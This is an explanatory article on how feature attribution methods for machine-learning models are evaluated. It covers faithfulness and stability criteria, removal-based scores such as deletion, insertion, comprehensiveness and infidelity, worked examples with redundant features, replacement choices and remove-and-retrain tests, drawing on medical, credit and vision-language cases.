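# Validating feature attribution methods: faithfulness criteria and objective tests of correctness

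## Feature attribution and why it is hard to check

Feature attribution methods explain a trained machine-learning model by giving each input a score for how much it mattered to the model or to one of its predictions. People use these scores to look for faults in models, find scientific hypotheses and decide what to change in the world. The scores are hard to check because nobody knows the right values outside specially built test cases. Researchers therefore judge attribution methods mostly by substitute criteria. The most important is faithfulness, which is how accurately the scores reflect what the model does. Another is stability, which is how little the scores change when the input changes slightly.

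### A model and its attributions

A typical medical example comes from a hospital in Wuhan. In *Time-updated explainable machine learning predicts short-term mortality in peritoneal dialysis patients*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) built models to estimate which patients with kidney failure would die within six months of a routine blood test. They started from 42 features, or input variables: four demographic ones, such as age, and 38 blood measurements. The model is a function, learned from past records, that turns a patient's features into an output, here a risk between 0 and 1. The target is the real-world quantity that the output should predict, here whether the patient dies within six months. The output was 0.83 for one patient who later died and 0.12 for one who survived. Among patients from later years, the best model gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived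 about 85 percent of the time.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) uses f for a model that takes the features x₁, …, x_q and returns an estimate of the target y. An attribution is a list of scores e₁, …, e_q, one for each feature. A global attribution describes the model as a whole, so a feature such as albumin has the same score for every patient. A local attribution also depends on the input, so albumin may matter a lot for one patient and hardly at all for another.

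Wang and colleagues computed both. In their global attribution, the leading features that doctors can influence included C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), albumin, haemoglobin and the red blood cell count. In the local attribution for the patient with a risk of 0.83, a short time on dialysis, few red cells, low parathyroid hormone and high haemoglobin all raised the predicted risk, while low C-reactive protein lowered it. Analyses like this are now routine in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, and 64 of the studies reported some method of explanation.

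Six attribution methods recur in the literature, and three of them use the model's internal computations. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the gradient method to image classifiers. This method takes the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the output changes as the pixel changes slightly. Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), averages each feature's gradient along the straight line from a neutral reference input, called the baseline, to the actual input. The baseline might be a black image. The method then multiplies each average by the difference between the feature's actual and baseline values. Layer-wise relevance propagation, from *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*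 (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), passes the output score back through the network layer by layer to the inputs, dividing it among the neurons so that the total stays the same.

The remaining methods need only the model's outputs for altered inputs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, sliding a grey square across an image and recording how the output changed at each position. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), runs the model on many copies of an input with random parts switched off, then fits a simple linear formula to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The formula's coefficients are the attribution. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's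 winnings among its players. SHAP adds the features one at a time, measures how each one shifts the expected output, and averages the shifts over every possible order.

These methods can give different numbers even for a model whose workings are fully known. Suppose a risk score adds 0.02 for every year of age, and a patient is 70 in a population whose average age is 61. The gradient for age is 0.02. SHAP, if the features are independent, gives 0.02 × (70 − 61) = 0.18. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 0.02 × 70 = 1.4. All three are calculated correctly, but they measure different things: the effect of one more year, of being older than average, and of being 70 rather than newborn.

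### What people want from attributions

Haufe and colleagues sort the uses of attribution into three purposes, the most common of which is finding faults in models and data. In a small demonstration of this use, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier in effect learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

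DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found a fault of this kind that nobody had planted. They trained models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using the same approach as several published systems. The models lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps, which are local attributions drawn over the image, often highlighted the edges of the picture and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Swapping these side markers between positive and negative images changed the output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

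A second purpose is scientific discovery, since an attribution might reveal a pattern that a model may have learned but no one has yet noticed. According to the review *Addressing antimicrobial resistance*, researchers at MIT and Harvard trained neural networks on 39,312 compounds, identified chemical substructures associated with antibiotic activity, and tested the most promising compounds in practice.

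People also use attributions to choose interventions. Wang and colleagues explicitly linked the top modifiable features in their SHAP analysis to treatments. This use requires much more of an attribution than the others do, because a treatment has to change the patient's prospects, not just the model's output. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of live births after fertility treatment, warns that a high SHAP score for a variable is not evidence that changing the variable would change the chance of a live birth.

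In the X-ray and antibiotic cases, the attribution suggested what to test, and an experiment then confirmed it. A wrong attribution in such cases does little harm beyond wasting an experiment. A doctor reading a list of risk factors at a patient's bedside usually can't run such an experiment, so the list itself has to be right.

### Why real data hold no answer key

It is easy to check the model's predictions against the hospital's records of who died within six months. Attributions are harder to check because the records don't show how much haemoglobin contributed to the model's output of 0.83.

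That patient's attribution is a little odd. Red cells carry haemoglobin, so the two measurements tend to rise and fall together, and in kidney patients doctors ordinarily worry about too little haemoglobin. Yet in LIME's attribution, a low red cell count and high haemoglobin both raise the risk. There may be a real pattern here, perhaps in the ratio of the two. The model may instead have learned a coincidence in its training data, or LIME's linear formula may describe the model poorly near this patient. We can't tell which explanation is right from the hospital's data alone.

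Sundararajan and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried to evaluate attributions for neural networks. They could not think of an empirical test that separated errors in the model from errors in the attribution method and from side effects of altering the data. One test measures how much of an attribution falls inside a box a person has drawn around the object in a picture. In their photograph of a butterfly, some of the attribution fell on the leaf beneath it. The attribution could be wrong, or the network could be using leaves to recognise butterflies.

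Sundararajan and colleagues proposed axioms, properties that any acceptable method should have. For example, if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero score. Haufe and colleagues accept such axioms as sanity checks but object that they do not define a correct attribution. An example from Sundararajan and colleagues supports this objection. Take a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), so that the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients follows the straight line between the two points, where the first number is always the smaller, so it assigns 1 to the first number and 0 to the second. The Shapley approach changes the numbers from their baseline values to their input values one at a time and averages over both orders. In either order, the first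 change has no effect and the second raises the output to 1, so each number gets one half. Both methods satisfy the paper's main axioms, yet their attributions differ even though the model is fully known. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either.

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between attributions of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering of features. They trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as how a method defines an absent feature and what it compares the input with. They consider the question of which attribution is correct usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers.

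The question "how important is this feature?" may have no correct answer, but attribution scores can be tested for correctness once someone specifies what they should measure. One can ask whether a slight change to a feature changes the output. In the earlier example, where the output is the smaller of two numbers, slightly changing the second number at the input (1, 3) has no effect. One can also ask whether a feature has any statistical association with the target, and in data built for this purpose the answer is known beforehand.

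### Plausibility, faithfulness, stability and correctness

Properties of attributions are easy to confuse, partly because papers name them inconsistently. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that papers use "robustness", "stability" and even "fidelity" for the same property. They sorted almost all of the computable properties they found into four families: robustness, faithfulness, compactness and homogeneity (whether explanations are equally good for different groups). These families do not include agreement with an independently known answer.

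*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard account of faithfulness. It defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have either without the other. A program that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones will probably produce sensible-sounding explanations, but nothing guarantees that they describe the model. Conversely, the explanation that pointed to the side markers on the X-rays made no medical sense, but it accurately showed what moved the output. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that looks reasonable but misrepresents the model. They suggest this may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to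 be suspicious.

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this definition of faithfulness is only intuitive, because no one has said precisely what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two of them. Researchers rely instead on working assumptions, for instance that similar inputs with similar outputs involve similar reasoning, or that deleting an important feature should change the output. Tests based on these assumptions are good at finding counterexamples to a method's faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, because any explanation simpler than the model must lose information, so they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness rather than classifying methods as faithful or unfaithful.

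Stability is different from either. A method that gave every patient the same list of scores would be perfectly stable but would provide no information about any of them.

An attribution is correct if it agrees with an answer fixed independently of any attribution method, and that answer depends on the question. Wang and colleagues write that the low C-reactive protein of the patient who died had an "incorrect effect" on the classification. This is a reasonable comment on the prediction, since the patient died and LIME showed the low value reducing the predicted risk. But LIME's attribution may still have been correct about the model, if the value did lower its output. A model may also rely heavily on a feature that has no association with the target, because the feature helps to cancel noise in another one.

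Jacovi and Goldberg argue that experts can't judge whether an attribution is faithful by looking at it, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Lundberg and Lee tested human judgment on very simple models, which they described to volunteers before asking them to divide the credit among the inputs. In one, a sickness score was 5 with either fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. The volunteers' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, another attribution method. The study is decent evidence that people find the Shapley division fair. But because the volunteers knew the whole rule, it has little bearing on whether SHAP is right about a model with dozens of blood measurements that nobody can hold in mind.

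Haufe and colleagues point out that, with models of that size, experts can err in both directions. They may reject a correct attribution because it reflects a real pattern they don't know about, which is the kind of pattern researchers hope to discover. They may also accept a false attribution because it shows what they expected. A radiologist who sees a model highlight the patch of tissue that looked cancerous will probably trust the model, whether or not the patch affected its output.

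Measuring how well people perform with the help of explanations does not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted words had no connection with how the model works. Haufe and colleagues also cite a growing number of studies that found no link between the presence of explanations and the joint performance of people and AI.

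Faithfulness and stability scores are appealing largely because a computer can calculate them for any model and any dataset, without an expert or an answer key. Researchers can test whether a good score is evidence of a correct attribution only when they know the right answer by other means. The question is when, if ever, these scores can replace a correctness test.

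## Faithfulness scores based on removing features

Most faithfulness scores evaluate attributions using the idea that removing a feature that matters to a model should change the model's output. Occlusion and SHAP use the same idea to compute attributions.

A removal test has four steps:

1. Rank the features by their attributions, from most to least important.
2. Remove the top feature, or the top few. An image model can't take a picture with a hole in it, so "removing" usually means overwriting pixels with a neutral or random value, and the choice of value can affect the result.
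3. Run the model on the altered input and record its score for the output that the attribution explains. Then remove the next features and repeat.
4. Reduce the resulting curve to one number.

In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's score for the input x. For a classifier, this is usually the probability of the class predicted for the original input, and the test keeps using that class even if removing features changes the prediction. S is a set of features, x∖S is the input with those features removed, and x[S] is the input with only those features kept.

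### Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion

The test began as pixel flipping. Bach and colleagues evaluated layer-wise relevance propagation on images of handwritten digits whose pixels had only two states, so they could "remove" a pixel by switching it to the other state. They also flipped pixels that the method had marked as evidence against a wrong class. When they flipped the pixels of a 3 that counted against an 8, the classifier eventually labeled the image an 8. The same procedure on a 4 raised the score for 9 only moderately.

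Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. They divided each image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels, ranked the squares by attribution, and overwrote them one after another with random colours. After 100 steps they had replaced 15.7 percent of the image. Their summary number is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

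AOPC = 1/(L+1) × Σ [s(x) − s(x∖Sₖ)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

Here Sₖ contains the k highest-ranked squares and L is the number of steps. They then averaged the result over all images. A higher AOPC is better, so an attribution does well if the model's score falls steeply at the start.

Samek and colleagues compared three methods on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three. On one collection, the gradient method did worse than a random ordering of the squares. They gave two reasons for its poor results. The images in that collection were unlike the ones the network had learned from, so the gradient described a region where the function was badly trained. The gradient also measures which slight changes would make the picture look more or less like a car, whereas the test overwrites whole squares. A low AOPC therefore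 doesn't show that the gradient is wrong about the effect of slight changes.

An AOPC is hard to interpret without a random-ordering baseline from the same model and data. In cluttered scenes, almost every square contains some evidence for the class, so removing squares in any order lowers the class score. Samek and colleagues found smaller margins over random ordering in the two collections with such scenes.

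Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two versions that researchers now use most for images. Both plot the model's score against the fraction of pixels changed and take the area under the curve:

- Deletion = area under s(x∖Sₖ) as k goes from no pixels to all of them. Lower is better.
- Insertion = area under s(x[Sₖ]) over the same range, starting from a blurred copy of the image and restoring the highest-ranked pixels first. Higher is better.

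Deletion uses the same kind of curve as AOPC but measures the area below it rather than above it. Insertion instead tests how little of the image is enough for the model to recover its original output.

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to stop grading attributions against boxes that people draw around objects. Such grading penalises a faithful attribution if the model uses the background, as in the butterfly example. This is a good argument against using the boxes, but it doesn't establish that deletion and insertion are neutral between methods. RISE, the attribution method introduced in the same paper, runs the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and gives a pixel a high value if the copies that leave it visible score highly. This is close to what insertion measures. For one network, RISE had an insertion area of 0.727, against 0.694 for LIME, and a deletion area of 0.108,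 against 0.122.

The shape of an attribution map also affects its score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. In an experiment on 1,000 photographs, computing the same method on a coarser grid improved its insertion score, while a finer grid improved its deletion score. The paper says this helps explain why RISE scores best on insertion while the paper's own method scores best on deletion. It recommends deletion because the early steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts far from it.

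The size of each removal step also affects whether methods can be compared. *Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation* describes pixel flipping on 70 chest X-rays, with single pixels set to zero for one method and whole segments for LIME. Because a segment contains many pixels, the two curves are comparable only if the horizontal axis shows the share of the image removed rather than the number of steps.

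### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the most common scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. These scores grade a highlighted set of words, R, instead of a full ranking:

- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x∖R). Higher is better.
- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x[R]). Lower is better.

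A highlight has high comprehensiveness if the model loses confidence without the highlighted words. It has low, and therefore good, sufficiency if the model stays confident when given only those words. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident after losing the words that supposedly drove its prediction.

To grade a list of attributions, one must first turn it into a highlight. For each dataset, DeYoung and colleagues took as many top-ranked words as people had marked on average. They also averaged the faithfulness scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words to avoid relying on a single cut-off.

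Their results illustrate the difference between plausibility and faithfulness. Attention weights, which a network computes to set how much it draws on each word, matched the human markings better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven. On a dataset of factual claims, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.212, against 0.034 for randomly chosen words. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the attention weights had a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the 0.487 of random words. A removal test can measure little if a model barely uses its input, and no method's comprehensiveness reached 0.05 on the dataset of clinical trials, where the model itself performed poorly.

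### Scores that use the size of attributions

Deletion, insertion and AOPC use only the order in which an attribution ranks the features. The attributions (10, 1, 0.1) and (3, 2, 1) therefore get identical scores, although the first feature has about 90% of the total attribution in one and 50% in the other. Two other scores use the attribution values.

Faithfulness correlation comes from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. It involves removing many sets of features, all of the same size, and checking whether the sets with larger total attributions cause larger falls:

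Faithfulness correlation = corr( Σ eᵢ over i in S , s(x) − s(x∖S) ), taken over sets S of a fixed size

Here eᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and a higher score is better. There are usually too many sets of features to try them all. For example, the 42 features in the dialysis study can form 850,668 different sets of five. Bhatt and colleagues therefore used a random sample of sets, and they acknowledge that the estimate may be inaccurate.

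A correlation measures only whether two quantities rise and fall together. Doubling every attribution leaves it unchanged. Adding the same amount to every attribution also leaves it unchanged, because the sets of removed features all have the same size. An attribution could therefore give every harmful feature a positive value, as if it were helpful, and still get a perfect score.

Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, is stricter. It treats the attribution as a prediction of how much the output will change:

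Infidelity = average over I of ( Σ Iᵢeᵢ − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

I is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input, and Iᵢ is its size for feature i. Lower infidelity is better. In the earlier risk score, which adds 0.02 for each year of age, subtracting ten years lowers the output by 0.2. The gradient of 0.02 predicts exactly that, so its infidelity is zero. The SHAP value of 0.18 predicts a fall of 1.8, but the SHAP value isn't wrong, because it is a total contribution and not a rate per year. Yeh and colleagues warn that these two kinds of attribution should be compared separately. For total contributions, the formula must be adjusted so that it doesn't multiply by the size of the change a second time.

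Yeh and colleagues also proved that the method with the lowest infidelity depends on how the tester chooses I:

| Change to the input | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature at a time | Gradient |
| One feature at a time set to zero | Occlusion |
| Random sets of features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Shapley values |
| All features moved to a baseline at once | Any attribution whose total equals the change in output, such as integrated gradients |

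For occlusion and Shapley values, the result holds after the adjustment for total contributions. Yeh and colleagues present these results as a way of unifying existing methods and designing new ones. The results also mean that the choice of I can determine which method scores best before the experiment begins. Low infidelity is therefore of very little use to a reader unless the paper specifies the changes it used.

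### A worked example with redundant features

Removal tests become unreliable when features duplicate each other. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) discusses a simple test that removes the most important word and checks whether the predicted class changes. In the sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", deleting any one of the three adjectives may not change the prediction, because the other two still make the review positive.

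A small model makes the problem exact. Let A, B and C equal 1 if present and 0 if removed, and let the model's score be

s = 0.6 × max(A, B) + 0.3 × C

The score is 0.9 when all features are present. A and B are redundant because either one supplies the same 0.6. C alone contributes the other 0.3.

| Highlighted features | Score without them | Score with only them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
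|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A and B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |

Between A and C, sufficiency favours A because A alone keeps most of the score. Comprehensiveness favours C because deleting A doesn't lower the score while B is still present. The two metrics also disagree when two features can be highlighted. Comprehensiveness then favours A and B, since removing both lowers the score to 0.3, while sufficiency favours A and C, which produce the full 0.9 without B.

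Deletion and insertion also disagree. Both areas are 0.65 for the ranking A, C, B, and both are 0.55 for the rankings A, B, C and C, A, B. Swapping A with B in a ranking doesn't change its areas, so A, C, B and B, C, A tie for the best score on insertion and the worst on deletion.

Faithfulness correlation can change sign for the same model and attribution when only the number of features removed at a time changes. Occlusion gives A and B an attribution of 0 and C an attribution of 0.3. Removing A, B and C one at a time lowers the output by 0, 0 and 0.3, so the correlation is 1. Removing A and B together lowers the output by 0.6, although their attributions add up to 0. Removing either of the other pairs lowers it by 0.3, which equals the pair's total attribution. The correlation across the three pairs is therefore −1.

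The ranking of methods by infidelity similarly reverses depending on how many features the tester removes at once. Shapley values divide the 0.9 equally, giving each feature 0.3. When the tester removes one feature at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 0.06, but removing all three at once gives occlusion 0.36 and the Shapley values 0.

These scores disagree because "A is important" could mean that the model needs A or that A alone would be enough, and only the second is true here. Measurement error isn't the cause, since the model can be written on one line and every calculation is exact. Redundancy of this kind is probably common in real data. In the dialysis study, for example, a model could probably use the red cell count in place of haemoglobin, or the reverse.

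### Three choices behind every score

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) give a general account of these conflicts. They describe a faithfulness score in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each one, and how to combine these assessments into one number. They rewrote eight published scores in this form without changing how any of them ranks attributions. In the table, the signs are set so that higher is always better.

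| Faithfulness score | Altered input | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Input after a random change | Minus the squared error of the predicted change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random set of fixed size removed | Actual fall, paired with the total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Highlighted set removed | Fall in the model's score | One comparison only |
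| AOPC | Growing top-ranked set overwritten | Fall in the model's score | Average |
| Prediction gap, important features | Top-ranked features disturbed | Size of the change, up or down | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the highlighted set kept | Minus the fall in the model's score | One comparison only |
| Insertion | Growing top-ranked set restored | The model's score | Average |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | All but the top-ranked features disturbed | Minus the size of the change | Average |

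As the table shows, comprehensiveness and the prediction gap on important features both disturb the features that an attribution ranks highest. If the disturbance raises the model's score, this counts against the attribution on comprehensiveness but in its favour on the prediction gap.

Shanklin and colleagues also proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a pair of attributions in the opposite order from the other two. Their proof uses a model with four features and three candidate attributions. One attribution gives each feature a value exactly equal to the fall in the model's score when only that feature is removed, so its infidelity is zero, but it ranks last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Removing a feature never raises this model's score, so the conflict doesn't depend on a strange model.

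Shanklin and colleagues argue that this disagreement arises because people share a general requirement that leaves important details open, rather than because they have rival ideas of what faithfulness is or use imperfect instruments to measure an agreed quantity. If the instruments were the problem, better ones should converge. All eight scores compare an attribution with the model's behaviour, but an attribution doesn't come with a definite claim to check. A highlighted word could mean that the prediction depends on it, or that it is enough to support the prediction. They conclude that the right response is to ask which version suits the use at hand, and to justify each of the three choices by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

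The A-B-C example supports them against the view that the scores are just imperfect measurements, since better measurement would not reconcile sufficiency and comprehensiveness there. Their case against rival ideas of faithfulness is weaker. The framework admits only scores that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, so all the scores in it necessarily share that standard. Someone who thinks an attribution should describe the network's internal computation would reject the standard.

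### The case of credit denials

Shanklin and colleagues tested their approach on explaining lending decisions, a use with legal consequences. In the United States, a lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rule requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but it does not prescribe a method for choosing them.

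Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing which factors to name in a notice to a credit applicant, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history. It then uses a form of the Shapley value to divide among these factors the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. The notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues showed that this amounts to choosing the notice with the highest score on a variant of faithfulness correlation. The procedure therefore contains a definition of faithfulness, which may or may not suit the purpose.

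They examined two parts of that definition, beginning with the reference profile. The bank's researchers illustrated their method with a very favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile just above the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender rejected the application instead of approving it, and one of the example methods in the official interpretation uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The notice should also show applicants where they fell short. The procedure already permits such a reference, so the setting narrows the choice of profile in this case.

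How to treat factors that work together is harder to settle. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley rule assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either unlisted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender had misrecorded the applicant's credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

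Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example but fail in another. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. A and B in the worked example have the same structure. Shanklin and colleagues find no rule in the law or in the purposes of the notice that settles the matter, and they leave the choices of assessment and combination to later work. Their method is good at exposing a choice that someone has to defend, but it didn't determine a single correct score, even in a closely regulated setting.

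### Insertion and deletion in current research

Researchers still use insertion and deletion to compare new attribution methods. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced VTRACE, a method for models that read an image and a question, write out their reasoning and then answer. It ranks image patches and pieces of text in one list. They compared it with seven existing methods on six sets of visual reasoning problems, recording how likely the model was to produce its original response as they removed or restored parts of the input. VTRACE outperformed all seven. With image and text ranked together, it raised the average insertion area by 7.1 percent and lowered the average deletion area by 18.0 percent.

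Yuan and colleagues chose these scores by following earlier work on reasoning models. They also define an attribution as faithful if removing its top-ranked pieces lowers the probability of the original response more quickly. This definition equates faithfulness with a good deletion score, so it leaves no room to ask whether the score is evidence of anything further. VTRACE itself includes a removal step, which blanks out the whole image or the whole text, measures how much less likely the response becomes, and rescales the attributions accordingly. Without this step, the joint deletion area rises from 0.187 to 0.200. The step may well correct a real imbalance between image and text, but it also makes the method more similar to the test used to evaluate it.

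VTRACE did about as well when the model's answer was wrong as when it was right. In the joint ranking, its insertion area was 0.626 for correct answers and 0.640 for incorrect ones. This is to be expected, because the formulas for insertion and deletion include the model's output but not the target.

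## Replacement values, unnatural inputs and retraining

A removal test overwrites features instead of deleting them, so the altered input may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. If the model's score falls, the cause may be the missing information or the strangeness of the input.

### What to put in a feature's place

Testers replace image pixels with black, an average colour, noise or a blur, or use a generative model to fill in plausible content. In text, they delete words or replace them with a mask token (a placeholder symbol). In patient records, they might replace a value with the average or with another patient's value.

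*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) distinguishes marginal replacements, which are chosen without regard to the remaining features, from conditional replacements, which are chosen to fit them. A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model returns the value of feature A, which is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and feature B is always a copy of A. For an input where both are 1, the score is 1.

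- A marginal replacement sets A to 1 or 0 with equal probability. The average score falls to 0.5, but half of the altered inputs have A and B different, which never happens in real data.
- A conditional replacement takes account of B. Since B is 1, A must be 1 too, and the score doesn't fall at all.

The conditional replacement produces only realistic inputs, but it gives A no importance in a model that uses only A. It measures whether A adds information that B lacks, whereas the marginal replacement measures whether the model uses A. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent. In the dialysis data, giving average haemoglobin to a patient with very few red cells creates an unlikely patient, but choosing a value typical of such patients restores much of the removed information.

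### When the score falls because the input is strange

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give a medical example in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. A network correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible, the prediction switched to "healthy". This systematic shift towards certain classes is called missingness bias. It would lead a removal test to count those irrelevant parts as important.

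In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each image of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

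Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that removing features did cause the original network's accuracy to fall, since the model was fixed and only its input changed. They object to unnatural inputs because people expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned from data, while its output on such inputs depends heavily on chance factors such as its random starting weights.

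They imagine a model that judges the sentiment of single words. Removing the only word leaves a mask token, which the model never saw in training. If two training runs both produce a score of 0.95 for "good" but happen to produce 0.9 and 0.2 for the mask token, the importance of "good" is 0.05 in the first model and 0.75 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word. This argument is better than the usual one because we can use it to explain why the score is uninformative without denying that the model responded to the change.

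### How the replacement changes the ranking of methods

Blücher and colleagues found that the choice of replacement can reverse a comparison between attribution methods. They removed pieces of images, starting with either the most or the least important, and filled the gaps with content from random training images or with the output of a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

| Replacement | Removed first | Best | Second | Third |
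|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random training image | Most important | Integrated gradients | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Gradient |
| Random training image | Least important | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most important | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least important | Integrated gradients | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Gradient |

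Integrated gradients came first in two of the four set-ups and last in the other two, so a paper that reports only one set-up could make it look like either the best method or the worst.

Blücher and colleagues compared replacements without using any attribution method. They removed pieces of images at random and measured how much of the model's confidence in its original class remained. The choice of replacement affected this measure far more than the number or shape of the pieces did. How natural the altered image looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it disrupts the model. Flat patches of average colour severely disrupted one network, but another with the same architecture still recognised heavily covered images because it had been trained to ignore blank patches.

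Their proposed remedy, symmetric relevance gain, is the area between the curves of the model's score for the two removal orders. A replacement that disrupts the model tends to lower both curves, so some of its effect cancels out. Rankings by this measure were consistent across 40 replacement strategies. This makes it harder to get a favourable result by choosing a particular replacement, but it doesn't show that the rankings are correct.

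For text, Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways and compared the models' accuracy. Accuracy was highest when they used the mask token or excluded the words from the network's attention. Averaging over plausible words from a language model regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points lower. One likely reason is that a plausible replacement adds evidence of its own. Blücher and colleagues describe this problem for images, where natural-looking filler inevitably resembles some other class.

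### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed to make the altered inputs familiar by training on them. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10 percent of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further versions with 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered training set.
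4. Measure their accuracy on the matching test set. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method.

They tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three image datasets, training five networks for each setting. The gradient method, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient method) all did worse than a random choice of pixels, in every dataset and at every level of removal. Without retraining, the same methods had appeared to work. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat random choice. Both compute attributions for 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared attributions, and VarGrad takes their variance.

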